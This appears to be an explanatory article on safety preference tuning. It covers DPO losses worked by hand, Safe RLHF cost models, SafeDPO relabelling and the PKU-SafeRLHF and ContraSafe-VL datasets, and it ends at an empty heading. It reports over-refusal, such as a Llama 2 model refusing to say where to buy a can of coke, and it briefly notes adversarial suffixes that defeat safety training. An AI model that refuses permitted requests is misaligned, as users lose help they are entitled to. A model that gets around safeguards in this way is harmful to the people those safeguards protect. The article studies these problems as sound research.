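# Preference tuning with pairs of safe and unsafe answers

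## How a pair of answers trains a language model

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using pairs of answers. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same query, and a label marks the better one. When "better" means safer, the aim is a model that favours safe answers, ideally also on queries that were not in any pair. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current version November 2026), Lambert (2025) describes three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions. Preference tuning then adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results further improves the model's skill in those tasks.

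Comparisons of this kind suit safety because many people could pick the more dangerous of two answers about poisons, even though few could write a rule for how much such an answer may contain. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

### One query and three answers

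Suppose someone asks a model which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. This query is sensitive, meaning that answering it could cause harm or that it resembles a query that could cause harm if answered. It is also harmless, and a good answer may prevent an injury. According to the Alabama Department of Public Health's *Don't Mix Household Chemicals* (2025), emergency rooms in the state occasionally treat people for exposure to bleach and other chemicals, often because someone mixed products by mistake. Some people add lemon juice to bleach for the smell.

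A model could refuse, and perhaps advise the user to read the product label or ask a professional. It could also give a safe, informative answer like the Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners*. Bleach and ammonia give off toxic chloramine gases, and bleach and acids (vinegar, many drain and toilet-bowl cleaners) give off chlorine gas. Signs of exposure include coughing, watery eyes and shortness of breath, and anyone who has them should contact a health care provider or the emergency services. Or the model could give an unsafe answer that explains how to make one of these gases on purpose and expose another person to it.

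For a study of models that act as safety judges, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, built a very similar set of answers to a request about household chemical hazards. The set also includes an in-between answer that describes the reactions accurately but leaves out the warnings. Three judge models marked answers of this kind as unsafe in 33% to 39% of cases, so the label on a pair can depend a good deal on which person or model assigns it.

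The three answers can form three different pairs, and a model could learn something different from each.

- **Safe informative answer over unsafe answer.** Both discuss the gases, so the topic cannot account for the label. What separates them is the purpose of the explanation and the presence of warnings.
- **Refusal over unsafe answer.** These two differ in almost everything, including length, tone and subject. A model can fit the label by avoiding instructions for harm, or by declining whenever bleach comes up, and nothing in the pair favours the first lesson over the second.
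- **Safe informative answer over refusal.** Neither answer is dangerous. The label rewards help, and such a pair can act as a counterweight to a large number of preferred refusals.

A developer could also reverse the last label and mark the refusal as preferred, which would train the model directly to withhold harmless information. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *SafeDPO* that answers labelled for general preference are not always safe when preferred, so some datasets carry separate safety labels.

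### Token probabilities and imitation

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the query and whatever it has written so far. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of a whole answer as the product of these steps. With x for the query, y for the answer, y₁, y₂ and so on for its tokens, and π for the model:

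π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The product soon becomes tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the multiplication into a sum. If an answer has 60 tokens, each with a log-probability of −1 (a probability of about 37%), its total log-probability is −60, which is a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. Such a small number is normal, because any exact wording of a long answer is very unlikely. The useful information is in how one answer's total compares with another's and how both totals change during training.

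The simplest training on answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate examples. Its loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

loss = −log π(y | x)

averaged over all the examples. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, used this loss to turn eight pretrained models into instruction-followers, with a collection of about 52,000 instructions and responses, before they began any preference tuning.

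If a developer applies SFT to the safe answer about cleaners, each step makes the tokens of that answer more likely. SFT doesn't use the unsafe answer, but it can still change that answer's probability. The probability might fall, since the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, or rise, since both answers contain phrases about bleach and ammonia and training can make those phrases more likely in either answer.

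### The route through a reward model

To learn from a comparison, a training method needs some link between answers and labels. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller favouring answer y₁ over answer y₂ depends on their scores:

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

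Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a lead of 2.2 gives it 90%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them. The later shortcut depends on this property.

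Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. It often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. With y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected answer, its loss is

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

which falls as the reward model scores the preferred answer further above the rejected one.

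After that, the language model itself goes back into training. It writes answers to a stream of queries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise has two parts:

average score of the model's answers − β × KL(π, π₀)

The reference model, π₀, is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model in training has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over answers that the model in training writes. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes that drift.

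Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so a language model whose answers become very different may get high scores for text that nobody would like. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it the model might produce only a few high-scoring answers. In safety training, a reward model trained on hundreds of pairs in which a refusal was preferred to an unsafe answer might give a stock apology a high score on any query, and without a penalty the language model could end up producing little else.

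This route works, but it is laborious because developers have to train more than one large network and the language model has to generate new answers throughout the last stage.

### How DPO removes the separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same assumptions and arrives at a loss that works on the pairs directly. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For a given score function, the best possible model is

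π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the score. Z(x) is the number that makes the results add up to one. Computing it would require summing over every possible answer to the query, which is impractical.

The next move is to solve the equation for the score:

r(x, y) = β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

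Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two scores. Z(x) depends on the query and not on the answer, so it is the same for both members of a pair, and it cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply. The DPO loss for one pair is

**loss = −log σ( β × [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β × [log π(y⁻ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x)] )**

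and training lowers its average over the whole dataset. The symbols are these:

- x is the query, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected answer.
- π is the model in training. Its parameters are the only thing that changes.
- π₀ is the reference model, which stays frozen.
- β is a positive number, which the developer chooses, that scales how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's.
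- σ is the logistic function, and log is the natural logarithm.

Each square bracket contains the change in one answer's log-probability since training began. That change, multiplied by β, serves as the answer's score, so the language model is also its own reward model. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this.

In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. None of the tasks was a dedicated test of safety. Developers have since used DPO on larger models and much larger collections of pairs. For example, they used it to train the open Tülu 3 models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters, on preference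 data built from 271,000 queries.

### The loss worked by hand

Return to the cleaners, with the safe informative answer as preferred and the unsafe one as rejected. Let β be 0.1. Say the reference model gives the safe answer a log-probability of −60 and the unsafe answer −50. The difference of 10 means that the reference model is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to write the unsafe text as the safe text. (The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

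At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both brackets are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693. The unsafe answer starts out much more likely than the safe one, but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on changes from the reference model.

After training, suppose the safe answer stands at −58 and the unsafe answer at −70. The calculation goes:

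1. Change for the safe answer: −58 − (−60) = 2
2. Change for the unsafe answer: −70 − (−50) = −20
3. Difference between the changes: 2 − (−20) = 22
4. Scaled gap: 0.1 × 22 = 2.2
5. σ(2.2) ≈ 0.90, and −log 0.90 ≈ 0.105

The table adds a point partway through.

| Moment | Safe answer | Unsafe answer | Scaled gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −60 | −50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Partway | −58 | −54 | 0.6 | 0.437 |
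| After training | −58 | −70 | 2.2 | 0.105 |

At the partway point, the loss has dropped by more than a third, but the unsafe answer is still about 55 times as likely as the safe one. A falling loss shows that the model is moving in the right direction, but not that the safe answer has become the more likely of the two, much less that the model would write a safe answer itself.

The unsafe answer's fall also accounts for 20 of the 22 points in the final gap, and the safe answer's rise accounts for the other 2. The loss would be the same if the safe answer had dropped to −65 and the unsafe one to −77. Cherednichenko and Klypa report such falls in the preferred answer under DPO, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

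A pair also influences training less as its gap grows. Rafailov and colleagues show that each training step raises log π(y⁺ | x) and lowers log π(y⁻ | x) with a weight proportional to σ of the negative scaled gap. In the example, this σ factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.1, so pairs the model already separates well have much less influence than pairs it still gets wrong. When the researchers removed the weighting, the model could degenerate.

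β determines how much movement is enough. With β at 0.01, the same 22 points of movement would give a scaled gap of only 0.22 and a loss of 0.589. Reaching a gap of 2.2 would take 220 points, which would move the model very far from the reference model. With β at 1, 2.2 points would be enough. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that the quality of a Llama 3.1 model's answers collapsed under DPO with β at 0.01, which agrees with earlier work that found the best results around 0.1 and worse ones at both extremes.

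### What the rejected answer adds

Imitation trains a language model to write like the example it is given. Training on a pair of answers also pushes the model away from the unsafe answer and toward the safe one, because whatever the two answers have in common tends to cancel in the loss, leaving the difference between them.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, isolated this effect with a trivial feature, the number of bold section headings. Their 3-billion-parameter starting model averaged 5.9 headings per answer. They first fine-tuned it to imitate answers with three headings, and the average fell to 4.4, as expected from copying. Then they ran DPO with three-heading answers as preferred and two-heading answers as rejected, and the average rose to 81.1. With the labels reversed it fell to 1.1, and with three headings on both sides it hardly changed, at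 6.1. The preferred answers in the first DPO run had fewer headings than the model already wrote, so the increase can only have come from the contrast.

The same researchers tried it on ordinary preference pairs whose answers all came from models weaker than the one in training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model began with an average score of 63.9 on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities. Training it to imitate the preferred answers lowered the average to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5, which is 8.4 points higher than imitation achieved. For safety work, this suggests that a preferred answer need not be especially well written, as long as it is better than its partner in the respect that matters.

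In the heading experiment, DPO pushed the model along the direction in the pairs and well beyond any example in them. The tuned model produced 81 headings, an unwanted result, and came close to making every word a heading. If the direction in a safety dataset runs from "detailed answer about chemicals" to "short refusal", little in the loss itself seems to stop the model from refusing more than its developers intended. The experiment concerns formatting and cannot show what happens with safety pairs, but it is a reason to measure refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful answers.

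### Attack success and over-refusal

Studies of safety tuning often report two rates, and lower is better for both. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get an answer judged harmful. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal as failing to give a helpful response even when a safe and plausible one is possible.

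Researchers compute them on standard collections of requests:

- **AdvBench** contains 520 short harmful instructions on subjects such as malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation.
- **XSTest** contains 250 safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast.
- **OR-Bench** contains 80,000 safe requests that models may wrongly refuse, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, plus 600 toxic requests as a check.

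A model that answers every request with "I cannot help with that" produces no harmful answers on AdvBench, so its attack success rate is 0 out of 520, a perfect score. The automated judges that Gupta and colleagues tested marked refusals as unsafe between 0% and 1.3% of the time. On the safe questions of XSTest, the same model would have an over-refusal rate of 100%, and the person asking about cleaners would learn nothing. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, call such a model perfectly harmless but completely useless. They included the unsafe questions to catch the opposite problem, a model that complies with everything and so never over-refuses.

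Both rates depend on the test as well as the model. The attack success rate varies with the judge, and the three judges in the study by Gupta and colleagues recognised between 73.5% and 96% of overtly harmful answers. The phrasing of the requests can matter even more. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reports that in the study behind AdvBench, safety-trained models refused the plain requests almost every time, but adding specially constructed strings of text to the end of a request raised the attack success rate above 80% on some models. A low attack success rate on plain AdvBench requests is therefore weak evidence of safety against a determined attacker.

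When Röttger and colleagues first tested for over-refusal, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. One of these questions was where to buy a can of coke. The researchers attributed the refusals to excessive sensitivity to particular words, which a model could learn from a refusal paired with an unsafe answer about bleach. Removing the system prompt cut full refusals to 14%. Newer models do much better on the test, and Cui and colleagues note that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 answers nearly all of the safe questions properly.

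OR-Bench measures how often language models refuse safe requests. One language model wrote toxic requests and rewrote each into five milder ones, and the benchmark kept the rewrites that a panel of three other models voted safe. Across 32 models, those that rejected more of the toxic requests tended to reject more of the hard safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order). Newer models typically refused fewer safe requests than their predecessors, but few of the 32 did well at both rejecting toxic requests and accepting safe ones.

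## PKU-SafeRLHF: collecting and labelling safe and unsafe answers

A tuned model's balance between harmful answers and needless refusals depends a good deal on its training pairs, and somebody has to decide which answer in each pair is better. An early large collection of comparisons came from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their models about once a week with new human comparisons. The public dataset, HH-RLHF, has about 160,000 samples in two parts, according to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026). For the helpfulness part, crowdworkers talked with a model and picked the more helpful of its responses. For the harmlessness part, they tried to draw harmful responses out of it and picked the more harmful one, so the other response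 is the safer one.

Each HH-RLHF comparison has a single label, so once a developer mixes the dataset's helpfulness and harmlessness parts, "rejected" can mean less safe or merely less helpful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs and found that 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. Only 3,969 pairs (8%) had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

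*BeaverTails* (2023) introduced a dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The BeaverTails team also released two models, one trained on each kind of judgement. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) describes them as a reward model for usefulness and a cost model for harmlessness.

### Writing the queries and answers

In *PKU-SAFERLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe PKU-SafeRLHF, a sibling dataset to BeaverTails. It contains 44,600 queries, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference records. All the BeaverTails queries came from the internet, whereas language models wrote 77.6% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers first wrote and selected 30 example queries for each kind of harm. They then gave a model the examples, the severity rules and a set of safety guidelines, and asked it for three queries of increasing severity that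 broke at least one guideline. In a further step, queries were given an invented reason for asking. For instance, a bare question about dumping industrial wastewater was rewritten to come from a factory owner who was tired of paying treatment fees.

Three small versions of Meta's Llama, with 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained through SFT to follow instructions, wrote the answers. Ji and colleagues wanted models that other researchers could retrain on a single machine, though the choice of model can also affect what another model learns from the answers. For each query, a model wrote one answer and then ten more. Software kept the three that least resembled the first, discarded garbled text and picked one of the remaining answers at random to pair with the first. The leftover answers went into the larger set of question-answer pairs.

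### Labels for harm and severity

A team of 28 annotators labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. They judged the effects the answer would have, so a refusal to help someone commit a poisoning is safe even though the question is unsafe. To count as safe, an answer had to be harmless in all 19 categories, which range from copyright and insults to cybercrime, human trafficking and animal abuse. Some categories overlap, and the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55.

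Unsafe answers also got one of three severity levels:

- **Minor** harm is slight, and people can deal with it themselves.
- **Moderate** harm calls for professionals or the government. It includes serious injury to individuals, and even death.
- **Severe** harm strikes whole groups and calls for national or international resources.

Instructions for gassing one person with household cleaners would probably count as moderate physical harm. Moderate harm makes up 72.5% of the unsafe answers, severe harm 14% and minor harm 13.5%.

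GPT-4 first labelled every item and explained its reasoning, and the annotators saw its labels and explanations before deciding on their own. GPT-4 then inspected 20% of each batch, a human team rechecked 10%, and researchers checked a sample of the rest. Ji and colleagues report 82.3% agreement between GPT-4 and the crowdworkers, and 88.2% between the project manager and the researchers. The first figure might have been lower if the annotators had not seen GPT-4's suggestions.

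### What a combined label hides

In the records with two labels, annotators chose the more helpful answer and, separately, the safer one. Helpfulness means accuracy, useful information and following instructions, regardless of harm. In one example from the guidelines, two answers explain how to steal corporate secrets, and the shorter one counts as more helpful because it gives the same information in fewer words. In the other records, annotators gave one overall preference.

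One pair in the dataset answers a question about breaking into a government database. Both answers are unsafe and labelled severe, but answer A is labelled more helpful and answer B safer. With a single label, each annotator would have to decide privately how to weigh helpfulness against safety. If one picked A for its detail and another picked B for its relative safety, their labels would conflict, even though the two might agree about every property of both answers. The training data also wouldn't show whether an answer won for its helpfulness or its safety.

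Separate labels solve this problem, but the safer of two answers may still be dangerous. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, and the model classified 82.2% of the preferred answers as unsafe. Only 6,962 pairs, or 16%, had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. A label can correctly identify the safer answer even when neither is safe, so these results don't necessarily conflict with *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), which puts the share of wrong labels at 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF and 38.97% in HH-RLHF.

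Whether an answer is labelled safe also depends on how strict the judge is. The dataset's own safety labels split the answers 54% to 46%, so GPT-4o-mini was probably stricter than the annotators, unless the pairs it saw were unusual. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which PKU-SafeRLHF labels flipped under a stricter policy, mostly for borderline answers that gave potentially harmful facts in a neutral tone.

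### A reward model and a cost model

*Safe RLHF* (2023) is a training method that uses both labels. The helpfulness labels train an ordinary reward model, r. The safety labels train a cost model, c, which gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. With y⁺ for the safer answer and y⁻ for the less safe one, the cost model's loss, as *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets it out, is

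cost-model loss = −log σ(c(x, y⁻) − c(x, y⁺)) − log σ(s⁻ × c(x, y⁻)) − log σ(s⁺ × c(x, y⁺))

where s⁻ and s⁺ are +1 if the answer in question is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. The first term gives the less safe answer a higher cost. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it.

An ordinary reward model has no such zero point, so it can rank two answers but can't show whether either is acceptable. The cost model can score both answers about the government database above zero and still rank A as worse. Ji and colleagues compared its scores with human safety ratings and found that zero was close to the boundary people drew between safe and unsafe answers.

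The language model then trains on this problem:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

subject to: average c(x, y) ≤ d

Here d is the cost limit, and the KL term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. To solve it, the method turns the limit into a price. Leaving the KL term aside, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the resulting objective as the average of

r(x, y) − λ × (c(x, y) − d)

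The multiplier λ (lambda) rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images, updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive.

Suppose, for example, that d is 0, a detailed harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a safe answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The harmful answer scores higher at λ = 0.5 (2 to 1.5), but the safe answer scores higher at λ = 1 (2 to 1). A combined label would have fixed this trade-off between reward and cost during annotation, whereas separate labels let training adjust it.

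One weakness is that the limit applies only to the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero, so the very harmful answer passes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors that address this or simplify the method. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee, RAD constrains the distribution of costs, and SafeDPO drops the reinforcement learning and reorders pairs by their safety labels.

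Ji and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by training the three models that had written the answers. The table shows how often each tuned model beat its original version.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, one label | Helpfulness, two labels | Harmlessness, one label | Harmlessness, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca-2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
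| Alpaca-3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Models trained with two labels scored higher in every comparison, though only slightly for Alpaca-1's harmlessness. The training method also changed, from standard reinforcement learning to Safe RLHF, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. Models trained on BeaverTails with two labels scored lower in all six comparisons than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with one. The quality of the queries and answers seems to have mattered at least as much as the form of the label.

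### Clinicians' preferences and clinical safety

Many preference datasets record only an overall choice, and developers may hope that experts consider safety when choosing. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with clinicians. On a platform called MOOVE, more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries cast 26,804 votes comparing answers from 13 language models, without knowing which model had written each answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy.

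The main analysis uses 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician voted and scored both answers. In 19.8% of them, the winning answer scored no higher than the loser on any of the available safety criteria. These were harmlessness, accuracy and, in most cases, clinical reasoning and handling of uncertainty. On harmlessness alone, the winner scored no higher than the loser in 46.0% of votes.

Those figures include ties. Clinicians rated the winner as strictly less harmless in 4.0% of votes and strictly less accurate in 2.1%, so the two answers had equal harmlessness scores in about 42% of votes. Two good answers can tie, and clinicians then have to choose on other grounds. The study is therefore good evidence that experts' votes often contain no information about safety, but weak evidence that experts favour dangerous answers.

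Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict the votes from different sets of features. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the variation than harmlessness and accuracy did (0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit called pseudo-R²). Both sets together reached only 0.731, so they overlap heavily. In medicine, completeness may also be partly a matter of safety, because a missing warning can hurt someone. Refusals and advice to seek care explained almost none of the variation.

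The clinicians chose the better answer overall, so the result is mainly evidence against using a single combined label. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators judge the narrower question of which answer is safer. Ties on safety still matter for training, though, because DPO could easily learn to prefer length or polish from a pair of equally safe answers.

### An audit of refusal labels

Votes and most labels from AI judges come without recorded reasons. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built a small dataset in which each label comes with the steps that produced it. They took 3,020 queries, about a third of them harmful, a third harmless, and a third harmless but likely to provoke a refusal. The model Qwen3.5-9B answered each query under three different instructions: to give a direct and complete answer, to refuse politely if the request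 could cause harm, and to decline anything that touched a sensitive area, even if the request was educational. This produced 9,060 answers, including many unnecessary refusals.

A second model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, then filled in a form for each query and answer. It recorded the topic, whether the query had an explicit educational, historical or fictional framing, whether it asked for a method or for steps, and whether the answer refused or gave substantive information. Eight fixed rules turned the form into one of five verdicts, here from best to worst:

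1. Helpful compliance
2. Justified refusal
3. Partial compliance
4. Unjustified refusal
5. Harmful compliance

A refusal is justified if the topic is sensitive and the query asks how to do something. It is unjustified if the topic is harmless, or if a sensitive query has one of the three framings and doesn't ask how to do something. A separate rule covers refusals that direct people to support for self-harm. The answer with the better verdict becomes the preferred one.

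The rules leave gaps. The question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix is a chemistry question that asks for no method and doesn't mention a class or a research project. If the model filled in the form that way, no rule would cover either a refusal or a helpful answer, and the pair would be dropped. So an ordinary kind of safety question may be missing from the data.

Only 465 pairs remained, mostly because of how Lyu and Rahmani planned their comparison with an AI judge. The rules gave a clear preference in 1,594 pairs. The researchers kept only queries for which the judge also produced a pair, then trimmed the larger set until both sets had the same number of pairs for each combination of verdicts, which left 481. After Llama filled in the query part of the form again, 11 of these pairs tied and another 5 had at least one answer that no rule covered.

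Only 73 of the 465 pairs came from harmful sources, although these sources had supplied a third of the queries. This may be because Qwen refused many harmful queries under all three instructions, and two justified refusals count as a tie. In total, 373 pairs reward a helpful answer over an unjustified refusal, and only 90 reward a justified refusal over a harmful answer. At least 17 of those 90 must therefore involve queries from sources that the researchers had classed as harmless. Part of the reason may be that Llama labelled queries as asking for steps too readily. In a check against six human raters, it marked 43 queries as asking for steps when the raters' most common answer was no, and never made the opposite mistake.

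At first, Llama was given one of the answers when it described each query. Refilling the form also showed that in 291 of the 481 pairs, its description of the same query changed with the answer. When Llama described the query without either answer, 65 of the 465 labels reversed.

Lyu and Rahmani then used DPO to train Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter model, five times on the old labels and five times on the new ones. Before training, the model refused 45.2% of the hard safe requests in OR-Bench. Training on the old labels lowered this to 43.8%, and training on the new ones lowered it to 40.8%. With either set of labels, the model refused about 85% of toxic requests, roughly one percentage point less than before training. Changing one label in seven therefore lowered over-refusal by 3 percentage points. However, the detector only checked for refusal phrases near the start of each response,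 so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's other answers were safe or useful.

### Pairs that differ in the image

If unsafe queries usually contain alarming words, a model may learn to react to the words. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, removed this shortcut for models that take both text and images. Their dataset has 53,101 queries, and 20,230 form 10,115 pairs with identical text but different images, one of which makes the query safe and the other unsafe. For example, one query asks how to set up attachments to shoot a group of people from a long distance, which could be about a camera or a rifle.

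A language model wrote the queries and discarded any that looked dangerous without an image. An image editor then changed a safe picture into an unsafe one, or the reverse. Editing in both directions stops a model from treating traces of editing as a sign of danger. Three AI judges voted on each combination of query and image, and a pair was kept only if they judged one combination safe and the other unsafe.

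Nine models each answered every query, and two reward models scored the answers for harmlessness and helpfulness. The preferred answer was the one with the highest weighted sum of the two scores, with 80% or 90% of the weight on harmlessness. The rejected answer was a random choice from the other eight, so it may be safe and only slightly less helpful.

Training adds a second loss to DPO. With q for the text, m for the image that suits an answer y, and m′ for the other image in the pair, it is

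image loss = −log σ( β × [r(y; m, q) − r(y; m′, q)] )

where r is the change in the answer's log-probability from the reference model. Unlike the DPO loss, this one compares a single answer under two images. A refusal should become more likely beside the rifle than beside the camera, and help with the lens should do the opposite.

Across eight safety tests, the average share of harmless responses from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL rose from 71.5% to 87.1% after SFT and to 96.9% after preference tuning. Training the same SFT model on the best of four rival datasets gave 95.5%. Over-refusal was 4.1% with 1,000 examples, 8.9% with 20,000 and 6.3% with the full set. Wu and colleagues found that removing the image pairs, or replacing the contrasting image with a random crop of the original, worsened the balance between safety and over-refusal. The average score on three tests of general ability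 fell slightly, from 46.9 to 46.0.

The two models that judged safety and refusals in these tests had also voted on the safety labels in the training data. Some of the gain may therefore reflect agreement with those judges. Human ratings of the same responses would help show how much.

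## SafeDPO: training when the more helpful answer is unsafe

Annotators who judge helpfulness separately from safety will sometimes correctly pick a dangerous answer as the more helpful one. For example, if someone asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing, a list of tactics can answer the question better than advice on managing frustration. Running DPO on the helpfulness labels alone then makes the model more likely to give the list of tactics. Kim and colleagues measured this effect on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. A cost model classified 45.5% of its answers to the test queries as harmless after SFT, but only 37.6% after DPO on helpfulness labels.

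Safe RLHF handles the conflict between helpfulness and safety with a separate cost model and a limit on the average cost. SafeDPO starts from a stricter rule that the model may never write an answer with a cost above zero. The resulting method is almost ordinary DPO, run on a relabelled dataset.

### From a strict rule to new labels

Kim and colleagues begin by changing the reward so that no amount of helpfulness can make up for harm:

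r_c(x, y) = r(x, y) if the answer is safe, and −∞ if it is unsafe

The exact solution behind DPO still applies, with the new reward in place of the old one:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r_c(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Since exp(−∞) is 0, the best model gives every unsafe answer zero probability. The safe answers share all the probability, and more helpful ones gain probability relative to less helpful ones.

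In an example from the conference poster by Kim and colleagues, a user feels upset and might do something bad. An unsafe answer encourages the user to act on the feeling, a refusal offers no help, and a supportive answer declines to support harm but offers help with coping. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reference model gives these answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their helpfulness rewards are 2, 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The unsafe answer's probability drops to zero. The refusal gets a weight of 0.3 × e⁰ = 0.3, and the supportive answer gets 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 29% for the refusal and 71% for the supportive answer.

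The last step is to put the new reward into the Bradley-Terry model. A safe answer's reward is now infinitely higher than an unsafe one's, so the safe answer wins with probability 1, regardless of how helpful the annotators found it. For two safe answers, the difference in reward is the ordinary difference in helpfulness. Two unsafe answers both have a reward of minus infinity, and since the model should never produce either, the pair should be left out of the training data.

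A developer can apply all this without knowing r or c. The only requirements are a helpfulness label for each pair and a safety label for each answer, with h = 1 for unsafe and h = 0 for safe. Let y⁺ be the answer that annotators found more helpful and y⁻ the other one. In terms of the household cleaners, the four possible combinations are:

- **h⁺ = 0, h⁻ = 0: keep the pair.** Both answers are safe, for example a clear explanation of which products to keep apart and a refusal. The explanation stays preferred because it is more helpful.
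- **h⁺ = 0, h⁻ = 1: keep the pair.** The explanation beats a vague suggestion for gassing someone, so helpfulness and safety agree.
- **h⁺ = 1, h⁻ = 0: swap the labels.** Annotators found detailed instructions for making the gas more helpful than a refusal. The refusal becomes the preferred answer.
- **h⁺ = 1, h⁻ = 1: discard the pair.** Both answers explain how to make the gas.

Kim and colleagues prove that the DPO loss on the relabelled pairs equals the loss on the ideal labels that the new reward would produce. How much data the method discards depends on who judges safety, and a judge as strict as GPT-4o-mini was on PKU-SafeRLHF might leave few pairs.

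The theory also assumes that, for every query, the reference model gives safe answers at least some minimum total probability, because otherwise nothing would be left after removing the unsafe answers. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since a safe refusal is always possible. But refusals alone can satisfy it, so the proof doesn't require the model to have a useful safe answer. Suppose the reference model in the example gave the supportive answer a probability of 0.001 and the unsafe answer 0.699. The same calculation would give the refusal 97.6% and the supportive answer 2.4%. The resulting model would be optimal in the sense of the theorem, even though it would refuse nearly every time.

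### The safety margin

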